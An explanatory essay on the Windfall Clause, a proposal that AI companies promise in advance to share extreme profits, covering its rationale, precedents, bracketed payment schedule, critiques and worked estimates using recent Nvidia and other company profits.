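# The Windfall Clause: AI Companies' Advance Promises to Share Extreme Profits, and What They Would Pay

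## What the Windfall Clause proposes and why

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. The threshold is roughly annual profits above 1% of the world's economic output. The company signs while such profits are still a remote possibility, and owes little or nothing unless they arrive. O'Keefe, Cihon and four colleagues set out the proposal in full in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

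The worry behind the Windfall Clause is that AI may come to do most of the work people now do for pay. The income from that work could then go to the shareholders of a handful of companies in a few rich countries. Governments could tax some of it, but they would spend most of the proceeds on their own citizens. The Clause is meant to get the companies themselves to commit to sharing the money worldwide before they earn it.

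### Who promises what, and when it bites

A company that agrees to the Clause is called a signatory. Governments, universities and groups of researchers could in principle build the same technology, but O'Keefe and colleagues write about private companies because they lead the field and because their directors owe duties to shareholders that complicate any large gift. The other party to the contract is the distributor, which receives the payments and either spends them or passes them on.

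Profit here means a company's consolidated income for the year before income taxes, so a parent company must count its subsidiaries' earnings. Under the contract, windfall profit is yearly profit above about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the GDP of every country added together. In 2018 the World Bank put GWP at $85.8 trillion, which makes the threshold for that year about $858 billion, nearly eight times what Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company in the world, earned. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached it.

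The Clause defines extreme profits as a share of world output rather than a sum in dollars because it might not take effect for decades. By then, a profit that looks extreme today could be modest relative to a much larger economy, and AI could cause that growth.

A signatory owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of GWP, then 1% of each additional dollar until profit reaches 1% of GWP. Above that, the rate on additional profit rises to 20% and eventually to 50%.

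An earlier, shorter version, the conference paper *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), instead defined the windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". Such AI is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An accountant can check a percentage of GWP but not whether a breakthrough was transformative. However, the percentage covers profit from any source, so a company that earned 1% of GWP from oil would owe the same. This probably matters little in practice, since no company has come close to earning that much.

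### Where the idea came from

The phrase "windfall clause" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe, the lead author, recalled that people at the Future of Humanity Institute had liked the idea for a while but had done nothing with it. They did not know whether directors could legally promise away money that would otherwise go to shareholders. O'Keefe took on that question as an intern in the summer of 2018, concluded that they could, and developed the proposal from there. The conference paper followed in December 2019 and the full report in early 2020.

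The proposal grew out of legal research, though O'Keefe said in the same interview that an economist might have been the more natural author because so much of the subject is labour economics and inequality.

The authors proposed the clause but wrote that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", and that a public discussion would be worth having even if it ended in rejecting the idea. When the interviewer asked why the world needs a Windfall Clause, O'Keefe did not accept that it does and said the clause might be one mechanism among several.

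### Four public reasons

O'Keefe and colleagues give four reasons why the public should want such a promise. (Companies have reasons of their own, such as goodwill and easier recruitment.)

Lost work is the most familiar concern. Past machines took over particular jobs, and new jobs appeared. Whether that continues depends on how easily businesses can replace human labour with automated labour, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If replacement is hard (an elasticity below 1), the two complement each other and wages rise as automation spreads. If it is easy, the share of income that goes to wages falls. At the extreme, people would be unemployable through no fault of their own, because a machine would do better at anything they might train for. Poorer countries could be hit especially hard, since cheap labour has been their way into manufacturing. The authors do not predict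 any of this, but they argue that a real chance of it is reason enough to prepare. The 2019 paper suggests that the money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that no market rewards, such as community service.

This argument has a gap, because mass joblessness could occur without any one company earning enough profit to trigger payment. If several AI companies competed hard and drove prices down, their customers would get most of the gains and many workers could still lose their jobs, but the companies would owe nothing under the Clause. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that upheaval may come without a windfall, and they want other policies for that case.

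The Clause fits the second problem, concentrated wealth, much better. Automation tends to shift income from wages to the owners of capital, and few people own much capital. One or a few firms may also naturally come to dominate AI. Serving an extra customer costs little, which favours firms that are already big. And if a system can apply what it learns in one field to another, a company gains by working in many fields and combining their data. The authors admit that if skills transfer badly between fields, the result might be a separate monopoly in each industry, and that better algorithms might make huge stores of data less valuable.

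If wealth does become this concentrated, even people who don't think inequality is bad in itself have reasons to object. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, resentment can turn into unrest, and great wealth buys political influence. The Clause only partly addresses these concerns, because it spreads money but doesn't change who controls the technology. The paper acknowledges that it mostly sets aside the question of who ought to control advanced AI.

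The third reason is a smoother transition. People who lose their jobs to automation would have something to live on, a kind of "unemployability insurance", and people whose living standards hold up are less likely to support drastic political responses. In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe argued that governments that expect to gain nothing from AI, and perhaps to lose industries to it, would also be less likely to do something destabilising if they had a credible promise of a share. This benefit could begin at signing, years before any payment, but only if people believe the promise, and a contract that will probably never pay is unlikely to reassure governments much.

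The last reason concerns norms among AI developers. By 2020 many companies had published ethical principles, and critics had started to call this "ethics washing". A binding promise of money is harder to fake than a statement of principles, though this argument would be stronger if signing were expensive. O'Keefe said the Clause turns a company's devotion to the common good into "a testable hypothesis".

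The more a signal costs the sender, the more it convinces people. But O'Keefe and colleagues also need signing to be cheap, because otherwise no company would do it, and a company that sees no chance of a windfall gives up nothing by promising to share one.

### Why the promise has to come early

The 2019 paper recommends that the Clause be in force before any single company has a serious prospect of windfall profits, and much of the proposal depends on this timing.

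The main reason to make the promise in advance is cost. A promise costs a company today the eventual bill multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. While nobody knows who will win, that chance is small for each company, so each can afford to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "the clock is ticking", because once a company pulls ahead, it expects to pay more and becomes less willing to sign.

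Waiting for governments to act afterwards has a similar problem, because a company with windfall profits would have enormous resources to fight a new tax. *The Windfall Clause* also predicts that bargaining will go better while conditions are calm than when some parties are already very rich and others resent it. It cites psychological research that found people give more when they commit in advance, partly because parting with money they already hold feels like a loss.

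O'Keefe also made a fairness argument in the interview, drawing on John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Both asked what rules people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. People who did not know whether they would be born in an industrial country or in one that developed later would probably have wanted the gains of the Industrial Revolution spread more evenly. AI companies are in a faintly similar position because they do not yet know which of them will win.

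Early commitment has a drawback, which the authors note: it fixes the terms without knowledge of the economy in which they will apply.

### Precedents

Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company that operated in the Belgian Congo, is an unusual precedent in the 2020 report. It made so much money from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb that its profits became a political liability. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the colony, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits. O'Keefe and colleagues rightly cite this as a case of a firm trying to share a windfall, but the attempt failed because nobody had agreed beforehand who would take the money.

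Other companies have committed fixed shares of ordinary profits. When Google filed to go public in 2004, it announced plans to give staff time and about 1% of its equity and profits, in some form, to its foundation, and it followed through the next year. In the 1960s and 1970s, the members of an informal "5 percent club" of leading American firms gave 5% of their pre-tax earnings to charity. These gifts were steady and fairly small, whereas a company bound by the Clause would owe almost nothing in a normal year and a great deal in a year of extreme profits.

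The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett, comes closer in ambition: billionaires undertake to give away more than half of their wealth. But it does not bind them. The Founders Pledge does bind, and to my eye it

 is the nearest match in structure. Technology entrepreneurs promise a percentage of whatever they make when they sell their shares, they promise it early, and they owe nothing if the business fails. The difference is that founders give away their own money, whereas directors who signed a Windfall Clause would be giving away their shareholders'.

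### Second thoughts, and signatories

In the discussion under O'Keefe's forum post *FHI Report* (2020), a commenter called Larks argued that the report had answered a weak version of the case against taxing corporate profits. The stronger version, which rests on the Chamley–Judd theorem, is that taxing investment returns discourages investment, which slows long-run growth and makes everyone poorer. In Larks's example, a project that returns 20% before tax would return only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% Clause payment, too little to be worth funding. The 50% rate is the Clause's highest and applies only to profit above a tenth of GWP. At the 20% rate, the same project would return 11%, so the deterrent would be weaker but still real.

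O'Keefe agreed that the report had not adequately addressed these points and that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent, but he maintained that the benefits probably outweigh the loss. Larks also objected that a charge on profit is a poor way to make companies pay for the harm they do, because being very profitable does not in itself harm anyone. O'Keefe replied by comparing the Clause to fuel taxes that pay for roads. Fuel use is an imperfect measure of road wear, but the two are correlated, and he expected windfall profits and large risks from AI to be correlated as well.

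No AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause as of December 2026. AABoyles (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether one would do so by 2025 (*Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*). The forecasters' final estimate was 1%, and the question resolved as "No".

Companies have made looser promises instead. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported in October that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. An entity inside the company would hold this fixed stake. A Windfall Clause, by contrast, would oblige Anthropic to pay an outside distributor a share of profit that rises as the company takes in more of the world's output. Investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in the year,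 so by the 2020 reasoning, signing one would already cost it more than it would have cost any AI start-up in 2020.

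## How the payment schedule works

A company that signed the Windfall Clause would calculate its payment each year from its profit as a percentage of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues offer one formula as a proof of concept, not a firm proposal. It resembles an income tax, with four brackets and a higher rate in each successive one.

| Part of the company's profit | Rate owed on that part |
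|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of GWP | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% of GWP | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% of GWP | 20% |
| Above 10% of GWP | 50% |

These rates are marginal, so a company that crosses into a higher bracket owes the higher rate only on its profit within that bracket.

As a formula, let *p* be the company's profit and *B* its bill, both as percentages of GWP:

- *B* = 0, if *p* is 0.1 or less
- *B* = 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), if *p* is between 0.1 and 1
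- *B* = 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), if *p* is between 1 and 10
- *B* = 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), if *p* is above 10

The constants 0.009 and 1.809 are what the company already owes on the lower brackets.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP). It owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP (0.009% of GWP), and 20% of profits between 1% and 2% of GWP (0.2% of GWP). The total is 0.209% of GWP, an average rate of about 10% on all its profits.

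| Profit (% of GWP) | Sum owed (% of GWP) | Average rate | Profit kept (% of GWP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.8% | 0.496 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.9% | 0.991 |
| 2 | 0.209 | 10.5% | 1.791 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 16.2% | 4.191 |
| 10 | 1.809 | 18.1% | 8.191 |
| 20 | 6.809 | 34.0% | 13.191 |

Almost all of the payment is owed on profit above 1% of GWP. A company whose profit doubled from 1% to 2% of GWP would owe 23 times as much. Because the 50% rate applies only to profit in the top bracket, even a company whose profit equalled the whole of GWP would owe an average of 46.8%.

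The 1% rate is about the share of pre-tax earnings that a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. The 20% rate is just under the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, so it would be something like a second corporate tax. The 50% rate has no similar benchmark. O'Keefe and colleagues justify it by arguing that a company earning over 10% of GWP would have few competitors left to worry about. They assume a profit margin of 20%, which would put the company's sales at half of GWP. With a margin of 50%, its sales would be a fifth of GWP, and it could still have serious rivals.

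### The six aims

O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for any schedule and conclude that theirs roughly meets them all, though it meets some better than others.

The schedule's best feature is probably its transparency. Anyone who can read a tax table can check a payment if they trust the two inputs. Profit comes from the company's consolidated accounts, and GWP comes from a body named in the contract, such as the World Bank. Precise terms also make a contract easier to enforce. The contract would need to specify which GWP estimate counts, because statisticians revise their figures for years.

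The schedule also scales with the world economy, as its designers wanted, so inflation and growth raise every threshold without anyone having to renegotiate. Oddly, if the world economy doubles while a company's profit stays the same, so that the profit drops from 2% of GWP to 1%, the company's bill falls by more than 90%. In one sense the company should owe less because it has become less dominant, but the people who lost their jobs to automation may need just as much help as before.

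Adequacy means the payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivate the Clause. Rates of 20% and 50% on profits of this size would raise a lot of money. Below the threshold, companies would owe a much smaller share, and one earning exactly 1% of GWP would owe less than 1% of its profit. This is the central criticism in the Collective Intelligence Project's essay *Predistribution over Redistribution*, which objects that the Clause "only kicks in once AI has caused quite extreme wealth concentration".

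The 2020 brackets are easy to change. Valenti's *The Intelligence Dividend* proposes 1% on profit above 0.25% of GWP, 10% above 0.5% and 25% above 1%. A company with profits of 1% of GWP would then owe 5.3% of them, instead of 0.9% under the 2020 schedule, and a company at 2% would owe 15.1% instead of 10.5%. Because the top rate is only 25%, a company earning more than about 12% of GWP would owe less than under the 2020 schedule. Valenti, a product manager who acknowledges not being an economist, is unsure whether the numbers are right, but nobody has derived the 2020 numbers from a model either.

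O'Keefe and colleagues include the 1% bracket so that a signatory pays small amounts well before it earns a windfall. These early payments get the company used to complying and make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding. They also force the distributor to set up its procedures while the sums are small, when people are more likely to argue about what works than about who gets the money. In 2018 only Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach this bracket, and Apple, the second most profitable company, would have owed nothing.

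*The Windfall Clause* describes a quick jump in a company's profit from the first bracket to the third as unlikely, so there should be time to practise. Profit would have to grow tenfold to cross the 1% bracket. That would take a little over three years if profit doubled every year and about two if it tripled, which isn't long to build an institution that can spend hundreds of billions of dollars well.

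The fifth aim is that a company should never be better off earning less. The schedule meets this aim because a signatory always keeps at least half of each additional dollar before tax. A schedule that applied the 20% rate to a company's entire profit once it passed 1% of GWP would fail, since a company at 1.1% would keep 0.88% of GWP, less than the 0.991% it keeps at the threshold under the actual schedule. Under Bostrom's original sketch in *Superintelligence*, a company would give away everything above a ceiling of perhaps a trillion dollars a year, so it would have no financial reason to earn more than that.

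A company that wants to earn more may still want to avoid paying what it owes under the Clause. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike pointed out that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the Clause for that year. That figure fits a clause like Bostrom's, which takes all profit above $1 trillion. Under the 2020 schedule, with gross world product at its 2018 level, the same company would owe about a quarter of its profit, which would still give it a large incentive to fight the Clause in court.

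Competitiveness is the aim I​ the schedule meets least convincingly.

A signatory earning 3% of GWP would owe 13.6% of its profit, while a rival of the same size that had not signed could reinvest that share. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that any company earning over 1% of GWP must already be extremely competitive and could still invest enormous sums. That is true, but it doesn't help a signatory much against an equally large rival. They also accept as valid the concern that investors might prefer companies that have not signed.

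A related problem is that the schedule does not distinguish between normal and excess returns. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in a Brookings Institution paper on taxation and AI, define the normal return on capital as what investors need if they are to invest at all, and the excess as anything above it. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing only the excess does not. Suppose a company has capital worth 20% of GWP and earns 10% a year on it, the least its investors would accept. Its profit is 2% of GWP, and it owes a tenth of that. A company that made the same profit with a tenth of the capital would owe the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood admit that the two kinds of return are hard to tell apart in practice, so the size of a company's profit may have to serve as a rough substitute.

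### One giant or ten large companies

Each signatory calculates its bill separately, so the total owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. In every row of this table, AI companies earn combined profits equal to 10% of GWP, and all of them have signed.

| Number of companies | Profit of each (% of GWP) | Total owed (% of GWP) | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.809 | 18.1% |
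| 2 | 5 | 1.618 | 16.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.045 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

One giant owes twenty times as much as ten companies that together earn the same amount.

Whether this makes sense depends on what the Clause is for. If the worry is that one company will become too rich and powerful, ten rivals are less alarming than a single dominant company. But someone who has lost a job to automation is no better off because ten companies share the profit. The ten may also have many of the same shareholders, in which case the income is about as concentrated as before.

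The same arithmetic penalises mergers. Two companies that each earn profits of 1% of GWP owe 0.018% of GWP between them, but if they merged they would owe 0.209%, nearly twelve times as much. Similarly, a company that earns 2% of GWP one year and nothing the next owes nearly twelve times as much as one that earns 1% in both years. A contract could address the timing effect by averaging profit over several years.

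Accounting for the number of companies is harder. If the contract based everyone's rate on the combined profit of all signatories, each company's bill would depend on how well its rivals did, and every new signatory could raise the bills of those that had already signed. Companies would then have a reason to discourage others from joining.

### How to measure the world economy

To add up countries' output, statisticians convert it into one currency using either market exchange rates or purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in a poor country than in a rich one. This adjustment makes poorer countries' output count for more, which raises GWP and every threshold with it.

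O'Keefe and colleagues use the World Bank's figure for GWP at market rates. If the figure at purchasing power parity were one and a half times as large, using it would raise the 2018 windfall threshold from about $858 billion to about $1.29 trillion. A company that earned 2% of GWP at market rates would earn only 1.33% at purchasing power parity, and its average rate would fall from 10.5% to 5.7%. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company in the world, would have owed nothing, because its 2018 profit would drop from 0.129% of GWP to 0.086%.

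Market exchange rates seem the better choice for measuring GWP, because a company converts its foreign earnings into dollars at those rates. Purchasing power parity is more useful for comparing living standards, and it depends on price surveys that are easier to dispute. But market rates fluctuate. If the dollar rises sharply, GWP in dollars falls, and a company that earns mostly in dollars may move into a higher bracket without doing any more business. The contract has to specify the measure at the start, because once a company is near a threshold, the choice could greatly change how much it owes.

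### Other ways to set the payment

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest several changes to their schedule. The mildest is to replace the brackets with a rate that rises smoothly. For example, the marginal rate could climb in a straight line from zero to 50% as profit rises from zero to 10% of GWP. A company with profit of 1% of GWP would then owe 2.5% of its profit, a company at 2% would owe 5%, and a company at 10% would owe 25%. This removes the jump from 1% to 20% at the windfall threshold, above which a company saves twenty times as much by shifting a dollar of profit elsewhere, though a smooth rate is a bit harder for an outsider to check.

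Fixed dollar thresholds, like Bostrom's trillion, would be simpler still, because nobody would need to estimate GWP or choose an exchange rate. But at 3% inflation, a fixed threshold would lose half its real value in about 23 years, and economic growth would shrink it further relative to world output.

O'Keefe and colleagues find market value, the total price of a company's shares, especially promising as a base for calculating payments. A company can use accounting to make its profit look small, but it can't easily talk down its own share price without upsetting its shareholders. Market value also responds earlier than profit, since investors pay for profits they expect. But the company may not have the money yet, and it could make a large payment based on investors' hopes and then see its share price collapse.

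The terms could also vary by company, with lower payments for those more likely to earn windfall profits. These companies would expect to pay more under uniform terms, so they might sign only if they owed less. Lower payments could bring in the companies whose participation matters most, but would also mean collecting the least from those most likely to earn windfall profits. The arrangement would also require agreement on each company's chances.

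### Shares instead of cash

A signatory could pay in shares. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and, on reaching windfall profits, issues 25 million more to a non-profit. The non-profit now owns a fifth of the company and receives a fifth of any dividends from then on, including in years when profit falls back below the threshold. The company keeps its cash to invest, but the non-profit gets money only by receiving dividends or selling shares.

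A variant uses contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a specified event occurs. Banks issue them so that their debts shrink in a crisis. Under the Clause, the bonds would instead convert when the company earned windfall profits. The distributor would hold them from the start, so it would own a financial claim on the company before any windfall.

O'Keefe and colleagues want these shares to carry no votes, partly because handing over control of a company can oblige its directors to seek the best price for it. By contrast, a US bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) would make AI companies transfer shares to a public fund and give the government voting rights and board seats.

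Korinek and Lockwood see a general advantage in owning shares, which pay a little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy, and can do so without discouraging investment. They group windfall clauses with equity-based alternatives to taxation. That grouping fits a clause that pays in shares better than one that pays in cash, because O'Keefe and colleagues themselves expect a cash clause to affect investment much as a higher tax rate would.

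They also hope that shares could stop investors from preferring companies that have not signed. A signatory could sell new investors preferred shares with a better claim to windfall profits than the distributor's. But the new investors' gain has to come from someone else. Suppose the Clause covers only the profit belonging to a company's original 100 shares, and the company then issues 900 exempt ones. The top rate on its total profit drops from 50% to 5%. Start-ups often sell new shares, so this could happen without anyone trying to avoid the Clause.

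### Capped returns and taxes

Another approach limits what each investor can receive. Once the dividends on a share reach a cap, the company pays the rest to the distributor, a model that O'Keefe and colleagues compare to OpenAI's 2019 structure. A cap deals more directly with a few lucky shareholders becoming extremely rich, but it isn't tied to the company's size. Early investors in a moderately successful company might hit their cap long before it earned 1% of GWP, while people who bought in late at a high price might never reach theirs. Shareholders who reach the cap would also still own part of the company but have nothing more to gain from its dividends.

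Finally, the schedule could account for tax. O'Keefe and colleagues leave tax out because of its complexity, but it has a large effect. With a 21% corporate tax and a 50% Clause payment, a company keeps 39.5 cents of each additional dollar of profit if it can deduct the payment from its taxable income, and only 29 cents if it can't. US law limits a corporation's deduction for charitable gifts to 10% of its taxable income. If taxable income is close to reported profit, a signatory would exceed that limit once its profits reached just under 2% of GWP, and would then pay tax on some of the money it gave away.

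A new tax on windfall profits could greatly increase the total a company pays. In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing a company from its obligations if its tax and Clause payments together exceed a reasonable level. But the company's home government could then raise its own tax until nothing remained for the rest of the world. The 2020 report argues that a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the Clause, but a badly designed national tax should not. Since nobody can write that distinction into a contract decades ahead, the report suggests that a signatory could petition an independent international body, which would decide whether a given tax should replace all or part of its payment.

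## What the schedule would pay, from today's profits to very large ones

At today's profits, the Windfall Clause would raise almost nothing. In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast a GWP of just over $128 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, as charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). On that forecast, a signatory would start to pay once its annual profit reached $128 billion, and its profit would count as a windfall at $1.28 trillion. Both thresholds are about 50% higher than in 2018, when they were $86 billion and $858 billion.

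### Current profits

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has already passed the first threshold. NVIDIA (2026) reported pre-tax income of $141.45 billion for the financial year ending 25 January 2026. Nearly all of that year fell in 2025, when GWP was $118 trillion according to the World Bank data in World Report Now's *GDP by country*. Nvidia's profit was therefore 0.12% of GWP. Under the 2020 schedule it would have owed 1% of the $23.45 billion above the threshold, or about $235 million. That year it recorded $21.4 billion in income tax and returned $41.1 billion to its shareholders.

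Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft also each earned more than $118 billion before tax in their 2025 financial years, so at least four American technology companies would have owed something. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco's 2018 profits were above 0.1% of GWP, and put Apple's at about 0.06%.

Nvidia's profits have grown sharply since January. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported operating income (profit before interest, investment gains and tax) of $77.5 billion, more than double that of the same quarter a year earlier. Operating income for that quarter and the one before it totalled $141.2 billion, about as much as Nvidia's pre-tax profit for the whole previous financial year.

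| Nvidia's profit | Amount | Share of GWP | Owed under the 2020 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025, before tax | $84.0 billion | under 0.08% | nothing |
| Year to January 2026, before tax | $141.45 billion | 0.12% | $235 million |
| Four quarters like the latest, operating income | $310 billion | 0.24% | $1.8 billion |
| Profit at the windfall threshold | $1,280 billion | 1% | $11.5 billion |

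Even $1.8 billion would be a small bill for Nvidia, which returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter alone.

Nvidia's profit would have to grow a little more than fourfold from $310 billion to reach the windfall threshold. That would take three years if operating income kept growing by 60% a year, as it did in the year to January 2026, and about two years if it doubled every year. The threshold would rise somewhat in the meantime as GWP grew. But to reach even today's threshold at its latest profit margin, Nvidia would need other companies to spend about $1.9 trillion a year on its products, or 1.5% of GWP.

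Even at this level, the definition of profit noticeably changes what a company would owe. About $8.9 billion of Nvidia's income in the year to January 2026 came from gains on shares in other companies. Without those gains, it would have owed $145 million instead of $235 million. If an AI start-up's value climbs, its investors may be able to record a profit, and owe money under the Clause, before the start-up has earned anything.

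### Who would have had to sign

Nvidia only partly fits the description of the firms the Clause was meant for. O'Keefe and colleagues define these as firms that build or use AI systems capable of generating windfall profits, or try to. Nvidia does release AI models, such as its Nemotron family, but 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from its data-centre business. Someone collecting signatures in 2020 would naturally have started with the research labs. If every lab had signed and Nvidia had not, Nvidia would have owed nothing under the Clause, even though it has made some of the largest profits from AI so far.

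Several companies can also share the profit from a single AI product. According to Nvidia, Anthropic is scaling its Claude model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which runs on Nvidia systems. A customer who pays for Claude there may add to the profits of all three companies.

The schedule sets a much higher rate on a company's profit above 1% of GWP, so the total owed depends on how profit is divided among companies. Suppose a chip designer, a cloud company and a model developer each earned 1% of GWP, or $1.28 trillion, from AI. If all three had signed, they would owe about $35 billion together. One company that did all three jobs and earned the same total would owe $524 billion, fifteen times as much. If only the developer had signed, the distributor would get $11.5 billion.

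To cover today's AI industry, the Clause would need signatures from developers, chip designers, cloud companies and possibly chip manufacturers. They would have to sign before anyone knew which part of the supply chain would make the most money. In 2020, few people would have predicted that Nvidia would earn $77.5 billion in a single quarter.

### The $5 trillion example

To show what a real windfall would bring in, O’Keefe and colleagues imagine a signatory that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060. They take GWP for that year from OECD estimates, at $268 trillion, and give all the sums in 2010 dollars. The company's profit is then just under 1.9% of GWP, and its bill has three parts:

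- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the company's profit. US consumer prices have risen by about half since 2010, so the payment would be more than $700 billion in today's money.

O'Keefe and colleagues chose the $5 trillion figure "only for ease of illustration" and do not claim it is more plausible than any other. The year has a slightly firmer basis. In the 2019 paper, they say they based it on AI researchers' projections of when AI would outperform people at all economically relevant work. One survey they cite put the chance of that happening within 45 years at 50%.

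The example assumes AI good enough to earn one company $5 trillion, but its growth forecast may not allow for such AI at all, according to a footnote in the 2020 report. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion and the company still earned $5 trillion, its profit would fall below the windfall threshold and it would owe only $45 billion. If its profit doubled too, it would owe $976 billion.

The 2019 paper also assumes, "for extreme simplicity", that the company owes $488.12 billion every year forever. Under the schedule, that requires profit to keep pace with the world economy. If profit stayed at $5 trillion while GWP grew by 3% a year, the payment would shrink each year, and after about 21 years the company would no longer be earning a windfall.

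### A wider range of outcomes

The next table applies the schedule to the 2026 economy. The left-hand column gives the combined profit of all the AI companies, assuming that every company has signed the clause and earns an equal share.

| Combined profit | One company | Three companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of GWP ($640 billion) | $5 billion | $3 billion | nothing |
| 1% ($1.28 trillion) | $12 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
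| 2% ($2.56 trillion) | $268 billion | $22 billion | $13 billion |
| 5% ($6.4 trillion) | $1,036 billion | $547 billion | $51 billion |
| 10% ($12.8 trillion) | $2,316 billion | $1,827 billion | $115 billion |

If GWP doubled or grew tenfold and profits stayed the same share of it, every sum would double or grow tenfold too. The economy would take about 78 years to grow tenfold at 3% a year, and less than nine at 30%.

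The table below shows how much each person would receive per year if the payments were divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people. Each cell gives the amount at today's GWP, then at twice and ten times that level.

| Combined profit | One company | Three companies | Ten companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of GWP | under $1 / $1 / $6 | under $1 / under $1 / $3 | nothing |
| 1% | $1 / $3 / $14 | $1 / $2 / $11 | nothing |
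| 2% | $33 / $65 / $326 | $3 / $5 / $27 | $2 / $3 / $16 |
| 5% | $126 / $253 / $1,263 | $67 / $133 / $667 | $6 / $12 / $62 |
| 10% | $282 / $565 / $2,824 | $223 / $446 / $2,228 | $14 / $28 / $140 |

Most of these sums would not change the life of someone in a rich country. Even the largest, $2,824, comes from a scenario in which output per person has risen from about $15,600 a year to $156,000.

The money would go much further if the distributor gave it to the poorest people. A single company with profits of 2% of GWP would owe $268 billion, more than the little over $200 billion that rich countries' governments gave in official aid in 2024. Around 800 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. Giving each of them an extra dollar a day would cost $292 billion a year, which the company's payment would nearly cover. If three companies shared the same profit, they would owe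 $22 billion between them, enough for less than a month of those payments.

The Clause would do far less to replace lost wages. At $20,000 per person per year, $268 billion would support about 13 million people, out of more than three billion workers worldwide. The $2.3 trillion owed by one company with profits of a tenth of GWP would support 116 million, but if one company earned that much from AI, the number of unemployed people could easily be higher.

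### How much of the gain AI companies could keep

All of this depends on whether an AI company could ever earn 2% or 10% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues call a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and say economists are far from agreeing on how concentrated the AI industry will become.

The schedule's payments depend heavily on what limits the price of AI. A company with no rivals can charge almost as much as its customers would otherwise pay their workers, but rivals limit the price to what the next best AI would cost.

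A simplified example shows how much difference this makes. Labour income is roughly half of GWP. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of all paid work, for which employers now pay $12.8 trillion a year, and the most efficient company can do that work for $1.28 trillion. Suppose also that GWP and the amount of work stay the same, and that the most efficient company serves the whole market unless a rival can match its costs.

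| Competition | Customers pay | AI profit | Owed under the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | just under $12.8 trillion | about $11.5 trillion (9% of GWP) | about $2.1 trillion |
| Best rival has twice the costs | just under $2.56 trillion | about $1.28 trillion (1% of GWP) | about $11.5 billion |
| A rival has the same costs | about $1.28 trillion | close to nothing | nothing |

The same people lose their jobs in every row, but the AI company gains in the first row and its customers gain in the other two. Those customers are mostly employers, who may pass the savings on through lower prices or keep them as profit. If they keep them, the gains could be spread over thousands of companies, all far below the threshold.

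Nvidia is the best evidence so far that a company can keep much of what its customers spend on AI. Its operating income was 67% of revenue in the latest quarter. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 75.0% in the year to January 2025, 71.1% the following year and 74.8% in the latest quarter. Revenue more than doubled in the year to that quarter, and competition did not visibly force prices down towards costs.

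Those margins also make profits above 10% of GWP easier to imagine than O'Keefe and colleagues thought. They believed a company would need at least half of all the revenue in the world to earn that much, but at Nvidia's margin, sales worth 15% of GWP would be enough. Their comparison with world revenue is also too strict, because half of GWP is much less than half of all revenue. GWP leaves out goods that companies buy and use up in making other goods, while company revenues count every sale.

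But Nvidia's profit is a cost to the companies that build and run AI models, and it is weak evidence of what they will earn. The 2020 report's case for large profits among developers rests partly on their exceptional access to researchers, data and computing power. At least the computing power can be bought, and Nvidia sells to all the developers.

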